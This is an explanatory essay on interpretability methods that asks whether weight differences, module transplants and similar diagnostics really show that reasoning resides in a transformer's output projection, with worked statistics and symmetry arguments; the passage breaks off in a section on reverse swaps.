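# Reading too much into weight-space diagnostics: when findings about where a capability sits in a model do not generalise

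## What is a weight-space diagnostic, and what do people infer from it?

A weight-space diagnostic is a test that measures or changes a neural network's parameters to find out which part of the network carries a capability. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. A large language model has billions of them, arranged in several hundred matrices. When a model can solve competition mathematics, people ask which matrices are responsible. A developer who knew this could train only those matrices and save much of the cost of training them all. The answer might also be a first step towards explaining how the model works.

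The usual result is a localisation claim, a statement that a capability depends mainly on a named part of a model. Recent papers make such claims about reasoning but name different parts. Shao and Wu (2025), in *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?*, place it in the output projection, one of seven types of matrix in the models they study. *ReasonAny* (2026) places it in weights with small gradients, meaning that small changes to them have little effect on the training error. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) places most of it in the late layers, while *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization* (2026) traces abilities to a small fraction of channels (single coordinates of a layer's vectors). These answers could all be true, since a type of matrix, a depth and a set of small-gradient weights can overlap. Each could also be an artefact of the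 test that produced it. To tell which, one has to know what the tests do to a model.

### Inside a transformer block

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks, also called layers. Each block computes something from the vectors and adds the result to them, so at any depth a vector equals the original token vector plus everything earlier blocks have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. After the last block, a final matrix turns the vector at the last position into a score for every possible next token.

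A block has two parts, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the computation in order, starting with normalisation. A common method, RMSNorm, divides $x_i$, the stream vector at position $i$, by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned scale. The normalised vector is written $\tilde{x}_i$.

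Attention consists of several heads that work in parallel. In each head, three matrices produce a query, a key and a value at every position:

$$q_i = W_Q\,\tilde{x}_i, \qquad k_j = W_K\,\tilde{x}_j, \qquad v_j = W_V\,\tilde{x}_j$$

Comparing the query at position $i$ with the keys at positions up to $i$ gives a set of attention weights that sum to one. The head's result is the average of the values under those weights, with $d_h$ standing for the size of the head:

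$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \qquad r_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

The output projection $W_O$ takes the results of all $H$ heads, stacked into one long vector, and maps them back into the stream. The block then normalises again and runs the MLP, which has three matrices (gate, up and down):

$$y_i = x_i + W_O\,[\,r_i^{1}; \dots; r_i^{H}\,]$$

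$$z_i = y_i + W_{\text{down}}\big[\sigma(W_{\text{gate}}\,\tilde{y}_i) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\,\tilde{y}_i)\big]$$

Here $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and $z_i$ goes on to the next block. The formulas leave out the encoding of word order and the small bias vectors that some models add. Each of the seven matrix types is a module. Their names in code are q_proj, k_proj, v_proj, o_proj, gate_proj, up_proj and down_proj, so "o_proj" means the output projection, usually across all blocks.

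The modules have different positions in this circuit. *Which the Eye Fears* (Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues, 2026) describes the query, key, value, gate and up matrices as taking their input from the residual stream, while only the output and down matrices add to it. Everything attention contributes therefore passes through $W_O$, so changing $W_O$ alters the effect of what the other three attention matrices compute. The modules are also less separate than their names suggest. Elhage and colleagues point out that within a head, $W_V$ and $W_O$ act together as a single map, their product, with only the averaging over positions in between.

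The modules differ in size too. Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 64 blocks, each with 40 query heads that share 8 key and value heads, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024). *Sable* (2026), a paper on cryptographic proofs about model outputs, gives the remaining dimensions for the instruction-tuned version: a stream 5,120 numbers wide, heads of size 128 and an MLP 27,648 wide. With these dimensions, the query and output matrices in each block have about 26 million weights each, the key and value matrices about 5 million each, and the three MLP matrices about 142 million each. The output projections make up only about 5% of the model's weights in total, so a claim that they carry most of its reasoning is striking.

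### Model pairs and training recipes

Most of the diagnostics need a base model and a second model fine-tuned from it, with the same architecture but different weights. "Base" here means only the starting point for fine-tuning. For example, one pair in Shao and Wu consists of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which its developer had already trained to follow instructions, and a version that the company DeepSeek trained further for reasoning.

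What lies between the two members of a pair is a training recipe, and three methods come up repeatedly.

Supervised fine-tuning starts from a collection of prompts with good responses. Training adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to each token in those responses, given the text before it. The Qwen Team used over a million examples for Qwen2.5, but the collection can be much smaller, such as the 1,000 worked solutions in one of Shao and Wu's experiments.

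Distillation here means supervised fine-tuning on responses that a stronger model wrote. DeepSeek made the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, the reasoning models in Shao and Wu's pairs, by fine-tuning existing Qwen and Llama models on text from its reasoning model R1.

In the usual, online form of reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers instead of learning from a fixed target text. A program or a second model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. The offline form learns from a prepared set of better and worse answers.

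A published model has often gone through several post-training stages. Qwen2.5's instruction-tuned versions had supervised fine-tuning, then offline and then online reinforcement learning. The weight difference between the first and last model mixes the effects of every stage. For *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) wanted pairs of models that differ by supervised fine-tuning alone. They searched the common open model families, including Llama, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek, and found that only OLMo2 and Mistral-7B met this requirement. So the choice of pairs already limits which training recipes a result can apply to.

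### Four kinds of diagnostic

- A weight difference is the fine-tuned model's weights minus the base model's weights, $\Delta W = W(B) - W(A)$; some papers call it a task vector. The researcher computes its size for each module, typically as the square root of the sum of squared entries, and asks where training changed the model most.
- In a module transplant, the researcher copies one module's weights from one member of a pair into the other, with no further training. If the base model gains the capability, or the fine-tuned model loses it, the copied module gets the credit.
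- Selective training means fine-tuning some modules while the rest stay frozen at their base values. The researcher then compares the result with a model in which every module was free to change.
- Ablation disables a part, for instance by setting its weights to zero, overwriting them with random numbers or skipping a whole layer. Whatever the model can no longer do, the researcher attributes to the missing part.

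The part can be a group of layers instead of a module. Zhao and colleagues measure, swap and selectively train such groups. *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) swaps both layers and whole attention or MLP parts between a model tuned for safety and one tuned for other languages. The more recent *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) picks out spans of layers by comparing gradients, then grafts their weights into another model.

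Much other work on the inside of language models tests activations, the vectors that a model computes while it processes a particular text. Unlike weights, which are the same for every input, activations exist only during a run. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026), for example, runs identical prompts through two checkpoints (saved versions of a model) and records the attention weights $a_{ij}$ in each. It then reruns one checkpoint with the other's attention weights at chosen layers, without changing any parameters. Swapping a middle band of layers moved the behaviour under study a long way towards that of the other checkpoint, with transfer scores of 0.72 and 0.73 in one model family, while ten control sets of layers scored between −0.29 and +0.14.

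A test like that covers a known set of prompts and a known point in the computation. A weight edit is less targeted because it acts at every position of every input, including the thousands of tokens a reasoning model writes before it answers. A small disturbance early on can therefore grow, and the researcher sees only the end result. However, a weight edit tests what training produced, and anyone with the model's files can make one without first deciding which prompts matter. *Ability Transfer and Recovery* combines the two approaches by using differences in activations to choose which parameters to move.

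### The output projection hypothesis

In a NeurIPS 2025 main-track paper, Shao and Wu used all four kinds of diagnostic to study where a model's reasoning comes from. They consider three possibilities. Reasoning might come from the whole model, it might come from particular modules, or it might be an illusion caused by overfitting to certain kinds of data. They argue for particular modules, and hypothesise that in a model that reasons well, o_proj is "the single or at least the most important module" for reasoning.

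They call their tests the Delta, Merge, Freeze and Destruction stethoscopes, in the order of the list above. The o_proj module changed most in every pair but the smallest, transplanting it helped one small model, training it along with a few other parts recovered much of the gain from full training, and disabling it in a range of blocks left conversation intact. They draw a further conjecture from the last result, a "division of labor" in which o_proj is mainly responsible for reasoning and all the other modules for conversation. If that held, output projections might work as plug-ins. A developer could keep one set for reasoning and another for, say, a specialised professional domain, and load either into the same frozen model.

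Shao and Wu write that their findings rest on a limited set of model families and reasoning benchmarks and may not generalise to all architectures or tasks. Some of their results are qualitative judgements without statistics. The conversation test reports only one conversation, and they call that evidence "admittedly weaker", though they saw similar patterns in other conversations. They offer the agreement between different kinds of test as a practical alternative to error bars. They also say that a theoretical understanding of what o_proj does in reasoning is still missing.

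Each test in the paper also depends on a numbered assumption. The one for transplants is roughly that if the base model reasons better once it has the other model's o_proj, then o_proj is crucial for reasoning. The experiments test whether the base model improves, but none of them tests whether such an improvement shows that o_proj is crucial, for example by using a model where it is already known which part carries an ability. The paper rightly labels this inference an assumption, but "crucial" could mean several things, and a given test supports some of them much better than others.

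### Six claims of rising strength

Here is what someone might mean, in order of how much a reader has to accept:

1. The part changed. Fine-tuning altered o_proj more than it altered the other modules.
2. The part suffices when moved or trained. A base model gains reasoning ability if it receives the fine-tuned o_proj, or if training adjusts o_proj alone.
3. The part is needed. Without its trained o_proj, the reasoning model would reason much worse.
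4. The capability resides there. Reasoning is in o_proj and not, to a similar degree, in other modules.
5. This holds for models in general, including other architectures, families, tasks and training recipes.
6. We therefore understand the model, or at least how it reasons.

People tend to infer the claims lower on the list from a result near the top, but each step needs its own evidence because the order is not strictly logical. A part can be needed without being sufficient, and it can be sufficient without having changed much.

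*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses a distinction from the theory of causation between three kinds of evidence: observing that two things go together, changing one to see what happens to the other, and establishing what would have happened in a particular case. The weaker kinds do not support the stronger claims. The paper's examples mostly concern activations, but the reasoning also applies to weights. A weight difference is an observation. It can show that o_proj changed during the training that produced reasoning, but the change could be a by-product. Showing that o_proj is sufficient for reasoning requires an intervention, either transplanting it or training it selectively.

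Interventions also have limits. Joshi and colleagues consider the case where changing some components changes a behaviour, and a paper then describes those components as "the" mechanism. Other components might have worked as well. If training only the MLP gave the same scores on the same problems as training only o_proj, o_proj would be sufficient but not necessary. Testing whether a component is necessary requires the reverse experiment, which removes the trained part from a model that has the capability and measures that same capability.

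Even a part that passes this test may not be where the capability resides. A language model can't do mathematics without the table that turns tokens into vectors, but that doesn't mean mathematics resides in the table. Researchers need to show that o_proj differs from other parts, which means running the same test on parts of equal size (a matched control) and on other capabilities.

The claim about models in general needs evidence from more models, especially ones unlike the first. The block described above is not universal. According to *ArchSpace* (2026), three of every four layers in Qwen3.5 replace standard attention with a mechanism called Gated DeltaNet, so it isn't obvious what "the output projection" should refer to in those layers.

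Overstatement of this kind seems to be common. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims about model internals in 50 papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. They attribute this more to loose vocabulary than to unreliable findings. Their count depends on how one interprets verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which are ambiguous in the same way as "resides in".

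We can know where a capability sits in a model without knowing what that part computes. Someone could know for certain that o_proj carries reasoning in every transformer and still be unable to predict which problems a model will get wrong. In an appendix, Shao and Wu warn that diagnostics like theirs "may be overinterpreted", leading to "an inflated sense of model transparency" that does not carry over to other architectures or tasks.

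## Does the module that changed most hold the capability?

The two models in a pair have the same architecture, so any difference in what they can do must come from the difference between their weights. Shao and Wu start from a similar assumption, that the weight difference "contains essential information" about the source of the reasoning ability. Adding the whole difference to the base model turns it into the reasoning model, so this is hard to deny. But the difference consists of billions of numbers, so researchers summarise it by its size in each module.

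The usual measure of size, the root of the summed squares, is called the L2 norm. For a module $X$ in one block:

$$\|\Delta W_X\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{m,n} (\Delta W_X)_{mn}^2}$$

Shao and Wu computed this for all seven modules, block by block, in six model pairs.

| Base model | Rank of o_proj by size of change |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | second overall, first within attention |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | first |
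| Llama-3.1-8B | first |
| Qwen2.5-14B | first, at least twice any other module |
| Qwen2.5-32B | first, at least twice any other module |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | first, by an especially clear margin |

They also computed each weight's change relative to its base value, $(w_B - w_A)/w_A$. The distribution of these relative changes had a single peak around zero in six of the seven modules, but in o_proj it had two peaks in every pair.

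Shao and Wu call it reasonable to guess from this that o_proj plays a pivotal role in reasoning, but they also ask whether the pattern might be "coincidental". Chance seems unlikely because the pattern recurs so often. A systematic cause unrelated to reasoning is the more serious possibility. All six fine-tuned models come from one developer's distillation, so their agreement can't separate the effect of learning to reason from the recipe's other effects. The measure itself might also favour some modules over others.

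### Module size

An L2 norm adds up contributions from every weight, so a bigger matrix gets a bigger norm even if its individual weights moved no further. If a module has $n$ weights and their typical (root-mean-square) change is $r$, then

$$\|\Delta W_X\|_2 = r\sqrt{n}$$

and a module with four times as many weights has twice the norm at the same change per weight.

The dimensions given earlier for Qwen2.5-32B are enough to work out how much this matters, and they agree with the parameter counts that Shao and Wu list for their selective-training runs. The last column below shows how far a typical o_proj weight must have moved, relative to a typical weight of the other module, if o_proj's norm is exactly twice as large.

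| Module | Weights per block | Norm at equal change per weight (o_proj = 1) | o_proj's change per weight, given a twofold lead in norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| q_proj | 26.2 million | 1.00 | 2.0 times |
| k_proj, v_proj | 5.2 million each | 0.45 | 0.9 times |
| gate_proj, up_proj, down_proj | 141.6 million each | 2.32 | 4.6 times |

Size could therefore account for a twofold lead over the key and value matrices, because the norm of o_proj's change would be 2.24 times theirs even if every weight had changed equally. Size can't account for the lead over the query matrix, which has exactly as many weights as o_proj. Correcting for size makes the lead over the MLP matrices larger than in the published comparison. They are more than five times as large as o_proj, but their change has less than half the norm, so a typical o_proj weight must have moved at least 4.6 times as far as a typical MLP weight.

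### Where two peaks can come from

A change of a given size also means more in a matrix whose weights were small. Relative changes take this into account, but many weights are close to zero, and dividing by them gives enormous ratios. Shao and Wu therefore clip the relative changes to the range from −1 to 1, which normally means that every ratio above 1 becomes exactly 1 and every ratio below −1 becomes exactly −1.

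This could create two peaks where there was one. Suppose that a module's base weights and their changes both follow bell curves centred on zero and are independent of each other, and let $\rho$ be the spread of the changes divided by the spread of the weights. The relative changes then follow a Cauchy distribution, which has one peak at zero and very long tails. The share of them beyond the limits is

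$$P(|\text{relative change}| > 1) = \tfrac{2}{\pi}\arctan\rho$$

With $\rho = 0.1$ this is about 6%, and with $\rho = 0.5$ it's about 30%. At $\rho = 0.5$, a histogram with bars 0.1 wide would show about 16% of the weights in each of the two end bars and 6% in the central one. The end bars are taller than the central one once $\rho$ passes roughly 0.3, or roughly 0.1 if the bars are 0.01 wide.

Under this model the two peaks appear first in whichever module changed most relative to its own weights. They would then be the same finding as o_proj's large norm, not independent support for it. Peaks at exactly −1 and +1 would almost certainly come from clipping, because those values mean that a weight fell to zero or doubled, and fine-tuning has no obvious reason to do either to large numbers of weights. Peaks well inside the range would need another explanation, as would any peaks at all if "clip"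 here means that the outliers were thrown away. One candidate is that most weights in the matrix moved by about the same distance, some up and some down. Hardly any relative changes would then be near zero, and the histogram would have a hump on each side. This pattern would reflect how the optimiser moved the weights and would have no obvious connection to reasoning.

### Different weights, same function

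Two sets of weights can differ a great deal and still compute the same thing. A function-preserving change alters the weights but leaves every output of the model the same, and attention allows many such changes.

Take one head, and let $W_O^h$ be the slice of the output projection that multiplies this head's result. What the head adds to the residual stream at position $i$ is

$$W_O^h\, r_i^h = W_O^h \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_V^h\, \tilde{x}_j = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\,\big(W_O^h W_V^h\big)\,\tilde{x}_j$$

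The two matrices appear only as a product. Now choose any invertible matrix $M$ of size $d_h \times d_h$, replace $W_V^h$ with $M W_V^h$, and replace $W_O^h$ with $W_O^h M^{-1}$. The product stays as it was:

$$\big(W_O^h M^{-1}\big)\big(M W_V^h\big) = W_O^h W_V^h$$

The attention weights $a_{ij}$ depend only on queries and keys, so they don't change either, and nor does anything later in the model. (If several query heads share one value matrix, as in Qwen2.5, $M^{-1}$ has to go into the slice for each of them. A bias vector on the values needs multiplying by $M$ too.)

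Wang and Wang (2026), in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, prove that this freedom exists in every head for a family of designs that includes Llama and Qwen. In their tests on GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, the permitted changes preserved the outputs to machine precision, while other changes caused large errors. As a result, according to *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026), anyone comparing weights can identify only the product of the two matrices from the attention output. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) shows that the heads can also be reordered, along with all their matrices, because this only reorders the terms of a sum. Doing this to a fine-tuned model would produce a large weight difference without changing the model's behaviour.

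An example with single numbers shows what this does to the test. Let $w_V = 2$ and $w_O = 3$, so that the head multiplies its input by 6, and suppose that the new task requires it to multiply by 7. Here are two ways to get there:

- Leave $w_V$ at 2 and raise $w_O$ to 3.5.
- Leave $w_O$ at 3 and raise $w_V$ to 7/3.

The resulting models produce the same output for every input. A researcher who measures weight differences would still attribute the whole change to the output projection in one model and to the value projection in the other. No experiment on the models' outputs could show that either attribution is right.

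The weights of full-size models can also be rescaled by any factor without changing what the model does. If someone multiplied all the value matrices of DeepSeek's 32B model by 1,000 and divided all its output matrices by 1,000, v_proj would have by far the largest weight difference of any module, but the model would give the same answers, apart from rounding. Rescaling both models in a pair can also distort the comparison between modules. If someone multiplied the token vectors, every o_proj and every down_proj in both models by the same constant greater than 1, the residual stream would grow by that constant, and each RMSNorm would divide it out again (up to a tiny term that guards against division by zero). The measured changes in o_proj and down_proj would grow, those in the query and gate matrices would not, and both models would behave as before. Measuring each change relative to the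 size of the original weights corrects for this second rescaling, but not for those that alter only the fine-tuned model.

This form of argument is best known from a dispute about why neural networks generalise to new data. One popular hypothesis was that training succeeds when it finds a "flat" minimum, a setting of the weights where small disturbances barely raise the error. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, considered networks whose nonlinearity sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number $\alpha$ and dividing the next layer's by $\alpha$ preserves such a network's function but changes its flatness, and by choosing $\alpha$ one can make a minimum as sharp as one likes. Flatness by the usual definitions therefore can't explain generalisation on its own, because the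 rescaled network generalises exactly as well as the original. da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025), in *Hide & Seek*, extended the argument to the invertible matrices in attention.

The dispute also shows that a measure which function-preserving changes can distort may still reflect something real, and that it may be possible to repair it. Dinh and colleagues accepted that the minima which ordinary training finds, and which generalise well, tend to be flatter. Later, da Silva and colleagues built a measure of sharpness that takes the same value for all equivalent weights, and found that it tracked generalisation in transformers better than earlier measures did.

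The change in the product $W_O^h W_V^h$ is the same for all equivalent weights, so it is a better quantity to compare. In the example, the change is $7 - 6 = 1$ whichever factor moved. But a large change in the product would be evidence about the value and output projections jointly, and couldn't support a claim that reasoning resides in o_proj rather than v_proj.

### Does training pick one answer?

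There is a good reply to these objections. Nobody rescaled DeepSeek's value matrices by 1,000. The two models in a pair start from the same weights and have their heads in the same order, and gradient descent follows a particular path to one setting of the weights rather than moving freely among equivalent ones.

The single-number example shows how. The gradient for each factor is proportional to the other factor, so from $w_V = 2$ and $w_O = 3$ the first small step moves $w_V$ by 3 units for every 2 units that it moves $w_O$. If the steps are infinitely small (an idealisation called gradient flow), and $g$ is the derivative of the error with respect to the product, then

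$$\frac{d}{dt}\big(w_O^2 - w_V^2\big) = -2g\,w_O w_V + 2g\,w_V w_O = 0$$

The difference of the squares stays at $9 - 4 = 5$ throughout. The only positive values with that difference of squares and a product of 7 are $w_V \approx 2.22$ and $w_O \approx 3.15$. Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025), in *Transformative or Conservative?*, describe all such conserved quantities for a single attention layer and show that adding a block's output to the stream doesn't change the block's own conservation laws. They also examine how the laws persist under stochastic gradient descent, which takes finite steps.

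So the weight difference in a real pair isn't arbitrary, and the claim that training changed o_proj most can be a perfectly good fact about that training run. The trouble is what the fact depends on. The conserved quantity comes from the base model, and equivalent base models have different ones. Here are three that all multiply by 6, with the changes that gradient flow makes to reach 7:

| Base $w_V$ | Base $w_O$ | Change in $w_V$ | Change in $w_O$ |
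|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | +0.22 | +0.15 |
| 3 | 2 | +0.15 | +0.22 |
| 6 | 1 | +0.03 | +0.16 |

All three start with the same function and learn the same new one. In the first, the value weight moved more, and in the last, the output weight moved over five times as far as the value weight. Dinh and colleagues prove a general version for the networks they study: multiplying a layer's weights by $\alpha$ and dividing the next layer's weights by $\alpha$ divides the first layer's gradient by $\alpha$ and multiplies the next layer's by $\alpha$. A module can therefore rank first just because the module it is paired with has large weights in the base model.

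The ranking also depends on the optimiser. Developers usually train language models with some version of Adam, which divides each weight's step by a running estimate of how large its recent gradients were. In the simplest case, this moves both factors equally far, by about 0.19 each in the first row, and the ranking disappears. Experiments on real models, including one that rotates the weights, indicate that the base also affects where updates occur (see training recipes, below).

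This reply supports only the first claim on the previous section's list, that the part changed. The measurement describes one path through weight space, from one base model under one optimiser, and a different path could have led to the same reasoning model. Even on a given path, a large change may have little effect if it acts on directions that the model's vectors rarely take, so some researchers prefer scores that weight a change by its effect.

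### Large growth that was only scale

Nobody knows which of these possibilities applies to o_proj, but Yu and Guth (2026), in *Localizing Transfer Between Memorization Tasks*, compared each weight group's growth with its contribution in a much smaller network. The network was an image classifier with six convolutional layers (which apply the same small filters across the whole image) and a final fully connected layer that outputs ten class scores. They first trained it on 50,000 photographs with random labels, which it could only memorise. Then they assigned new random labels and trained it again.

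Training on the first task sped up learning on the second, although the two sets of labels were unrelated. After a warm-up of about five epochs (passes through the data), each further epoch on the first task saved about one epoch on the second. Training first on images of pure noise also helped. To find out which weights were responsible, Yu and Guth kept one group at its trained values, reset all the others to their starting values, and measured how quickly the network learned the second task. In a further test, they also scaled the kept weights back down to their original overall size without changing their proportions.

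| Weights kept | Growth in norm, random labels | Growth in norm, noise images | Benefit when kept alone | Benefit after undoing the growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer | 23.7 times | 14.4 times | substantial | gone |
| Convolutional layers | 1.14 times | 1.19 times | substantial | nearly unchanged for random labels, weaker for noise |
| Batch normalisation | 1.05 times | 1.01 times | little | – |

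Growth in norm can understate how much a layer changed, because weights can move a long way without growing. Even so, the final layer changed at least ten times as much as the convolutional weights, relative to their original norms. Its norm grew 23.7-fold, so it must have changed by at least 22.7 times its original norm, while the convolutional weights could have changed by at most 2.14 times theirs, even if every one of them had reversed its sign. Yet everything the final layer contributed came from being larger. Yu and Guth point out that with a fixed learning rate, larger weights can produce larger gradient updates, which speeds up the next round of training whatever the first round was about. The convolutional weights' contribution depended on their arrangement. Part of it lay in their covariance, roughly the pattern of which inputs a layer's filters weight together, since keeping only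 that pattern preserved some of the benefit.

The comparison between the two groups is uneven because each convolutional layer in this network feeds into batch normalisation, which removes the scale of its input. Shrinking those layers' weights therefore doesn't change what the network computes and could only affect how fast they learn afterwards, whereas shrinking the final layer changes the scores the network produces. The study also used only one small network and one set of images, and measured the benefit in training speed, which is a very different setting from a language model solving competition problems.

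It does give a clear case where ranking weights by how much they changed would have put a mere increase in scale at the top. Shao and Wu don't separate the change in o_proj into scale and arrangement, so their norms don't show how much of its lead comes from scale alone. Scale might still matter in a language model, since a uniformly larger o_proj amplifies everything that attention adds to the residual stream. To find out, one has to put the changed weights into the base model and test what it can do.

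## Does transplanting a module show what it carries?

In a typical module transplant, researchers replace one type of module in every block of the base model with the fine-tuned model's version, then test the hybrid and both original models on the same problems. If the hybrid reliably solves more of them than the base model, the copied weights must have contributed to the improvement, since nothing else changed.

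Shao and Wu made hybrids of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and DeepSeek's distilled version of it by transplanting modules. The test problems came from AIME 2024, a set of 30 from an American mathematics competition. They expected the hybrids to produce gibberish, or at best normal sentences unrelated to the problems.

| Module taken from the reasoning model | Score | Correct out of 30 | Average answer length (tokens) |
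|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.067 | 2 | 2,421 |
| o_proj | 0.200 | 6 | 5,418 |
| Query, key and value projections | 0.000 | 0 | 2,058 |
| MLP | 0.000 | 0 | 15,532 |
| All (reasoning model) | 0.233 | 7 | 11,892 |

The hybrid with the new o_proj scored within one problem of the full reasoning model. On a question about how long a walk takes, it reasoned its way to the correct answer, 204 minutes. The hybrid with new query, key and value projections answered 12 minutes, and the one with a new MLP kept repeating a few words about walking speeds. Shao and Wu write that these results make them confident that o_proj is the key component for reasoning.

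### Six problems out of thirty

The whole improvement is four problems. Suppose that o_proj made no difference, so that the eight correct answers of the two models fell at random among their 60 attempts. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 2 and 6 is then

$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{2} \frac{\binom{30}{k}\binom{30}{8-k}}{\binom{60}{8}} \approx 0.25$$

This is Fisher's exact test, which treats the two sets of attempts as unrelated, although both models faced the same problems. A paired test uses only the problems on which the two models differ. In the best case for o_proj, the hybrid kept both of the base model's correct answers and added four. Four differences in the same direction have a two-sided probability of $2 \times (1/2)^4 = 0.125$. If the hybrid instead lost one correct answer and gained five, the probability is 0.22.

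Neither test meets the usual threshold of 0.05, and the experiment had little chance of meeting it. To reach it, a paired test needs at least six gains and no losses, which would have meant eight correct answers, one more than the reasoning model got. Even the reasoning model's lead over the base model, 7 to 2, gives a Fisher p of about 0.15. The result is therefore compatible with a large benefit from o_proj or none.

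The evidence for a difference between the transplants is somewhat stronger. The o_proj hybrid got six answers right and the other two got none (p ≈ 0.02 by Fisher's exact test, p = 0.03 by a paired test), so moving o_proj probably did have a different effect from moving either of the other groups. But this could be because the other transplants do more damage. The MLP hybrid's output had clearly broken down, and in the 32B model an MLP transplant replaces 16 times as many weights as an o_proj transplant. Moving q_proj alone would have been a fairer comparison, because it is the same size as o_proj.

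Small samples are a wider problem with transplants. Yoon, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Learning*, copied matrices between pairs of small models and report that a weak model reached up to twice its original accuracy. In the Phi-3 pair, this doubling was a rise from three correct answers out of 50 to six. They also tried five different numbers of matrices in each setting and reported only the best, which makes a lucky result more likely to be reported.

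Repeating a run shows how much a score varies by chance. In one experiment in *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, a model with unmodified weights solved 30, 39 and 35 of the same 87 problems in three runs, a range of nine problems.

### What else can raise the score

Even if the gain from o_proj is real, it might have little to do with a transferred ability to reason. The transplanted o_proj more than doubled the average length of the answers, and a model that writes more has more chances to check its work. The gain could also come from formatting, because a base model may lose marks for not presenting its answer as asked. Shao and Wu noticed that their hybrids often produced nonsense through the usual chat interface, so they switched to plain text generation and wrote their own evaluation code.

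*Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* controls for several of these problems, though it moves whole layers rather than single modules. For each of six model pairs, it measures how similar each layer's activations are to those elsewhere in the model, and picks a run of neighbouring layers where this pattern of similarity changed most during reasoning training. It then copies all the weights in those layers into an instruction-tuned model, which already follows the prompt format. As controls, it transplants the same number of layers from other positions.

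Transplanting the chosen layers raised accuracy on AIME 2024 by an average of 4.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 6.6), although two of the six models got slightly worse. Control transplants that didn't overlap the chosen layers lowered accuracy on average. So a transplant can give evidence about location when there are controls to compare it with. Transplants at the peaks of relative weight change did worse than those at the chosen layers in all 18 combinations of model and benchmark, so the best location wasn't where the weights had changed most.

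The controls also weaken Shao and Wu's argument from the o_proj hybrid's success on several problems that the base model couldn't solve. In the layer experiments, models given the chosen layers solved 18.1% of the problems that the host had failed, but models given layers from the wrong places still solved 10.0%. Almost any disturbance should produce some new successes, because problems near the edge of a model's ability can go either way. The control transplants differed in losing more of the host's old successes, 17.8% against 8.1% for the chosen layers.

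To test whether longer outputs explained the gains, the same study forced five of the unmodified models to keep writing whenever they stopped early. On the easier problems, two of the five did better this way than with a transplant. On AIME, four did better with the transplant, and the fifth stayed near zero with either method. Extra length can therefore explain some of the gains but not others. Shao and Wu did not run this comparison for o_proj.

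### When two modules only work together

Shao and Wu report that at 7B parameters, transplanting o_proj no longer notably improved results on difficult mathematics, though it did no harm and still made the answers longer. Transplanting the attention inputs or the MLP still caused serious damage.

They attribute this to a mismatch in normalisation. The learned scales in RMSNorm differ more between the two models in the larger pair, so the new o_proj may be incompatible with the base model's scales. They tested this by transplanting the normalisation weights along with o_proj. The hybrid still failed to reason effectively, which they put down to the base model's remaining weights being incompatible with the new normalisation.

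This could well be right, but it makes the test lopsided. A successful transplant counts as evidence that o_proj is crucial, while a failed one is attributed to incompatibility and doesn't count against that claim. The 7B result does contradict the claim that o_proj alone is enough to give that base model the ability, but it doesn't show that o_proj is irrelevant.

Take one attention head with two internal channels. The value projection multiplies the input $x$ by $v_1$ and $v_2$ to fill the channels, and the output projection multiplies the channels by $o_1$ and $o_2$ and adds them up. With attention on a single position, the head contributes

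$$(o_1 v_1 + o_2 v_2)\,x$$

The base model uses only the first channel, so $v = (1, 0)$ and $o = (1, 0)$. Fine-tuning turns on the second channel in both vectors, giving $v = (1, 1)$ and $o = (1, 1)$. Suppose a problem requires the head to multiply its input by 2.

| Value projection | Output projection | Head multiplies by | Problem solved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| base | base | 1 | no |
| base | fine-tuned | 1 | no |
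| fine-tuned | base | 1 | no |
| fine-tuned | fine-tuned | 2 | yes |

Either transplant alone does nothing, because it opens only one end of the channel. Moving both recovers everything. (Real weights would be small and not exactly zero, so the single transplants would do a little.) If $f$ is the result for a given set of transplanted modules, the interaction between the two is

$$f(v, o) - f(v) - f(o) + f(\text{none}) = 2 - 1 - 1 + 1 = 1$$

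which here is the entire effect of fine-tuning. A researcher who tried the modules one at a time would conclude that neither mattered.

Seven types of module give 128 possible combinations, ignoring normalisation and the matrices that handle tokens. Shao and Wu's table covers five of these combinations. Both of their attention transplants separate the value projection from the output projection, though these two matrices act as a single map within a head.

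That separation brings back the problem of function-preserving changes. If someone reversed the sign of all four fine-tuned numbers in the example, the fine-tuned model would behave exactly as before. Moving its output projection alone would then make the head multiply by −1 instead of 1, while moving both projections would still give 2. Two models in a real pair start from the same weights, so a complete reversal is unlikely, but smaller shifts could still make a transplant of o_proj fail when moving v_proj with it would have worked.

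### Swapping in both directions

One remedy is to also run the experiment in reverse, putting base weights into the fine-tuned model. In the example, restoring either base projection brings the multiplier back to 1, so the reverse test correctly identifies both projections.

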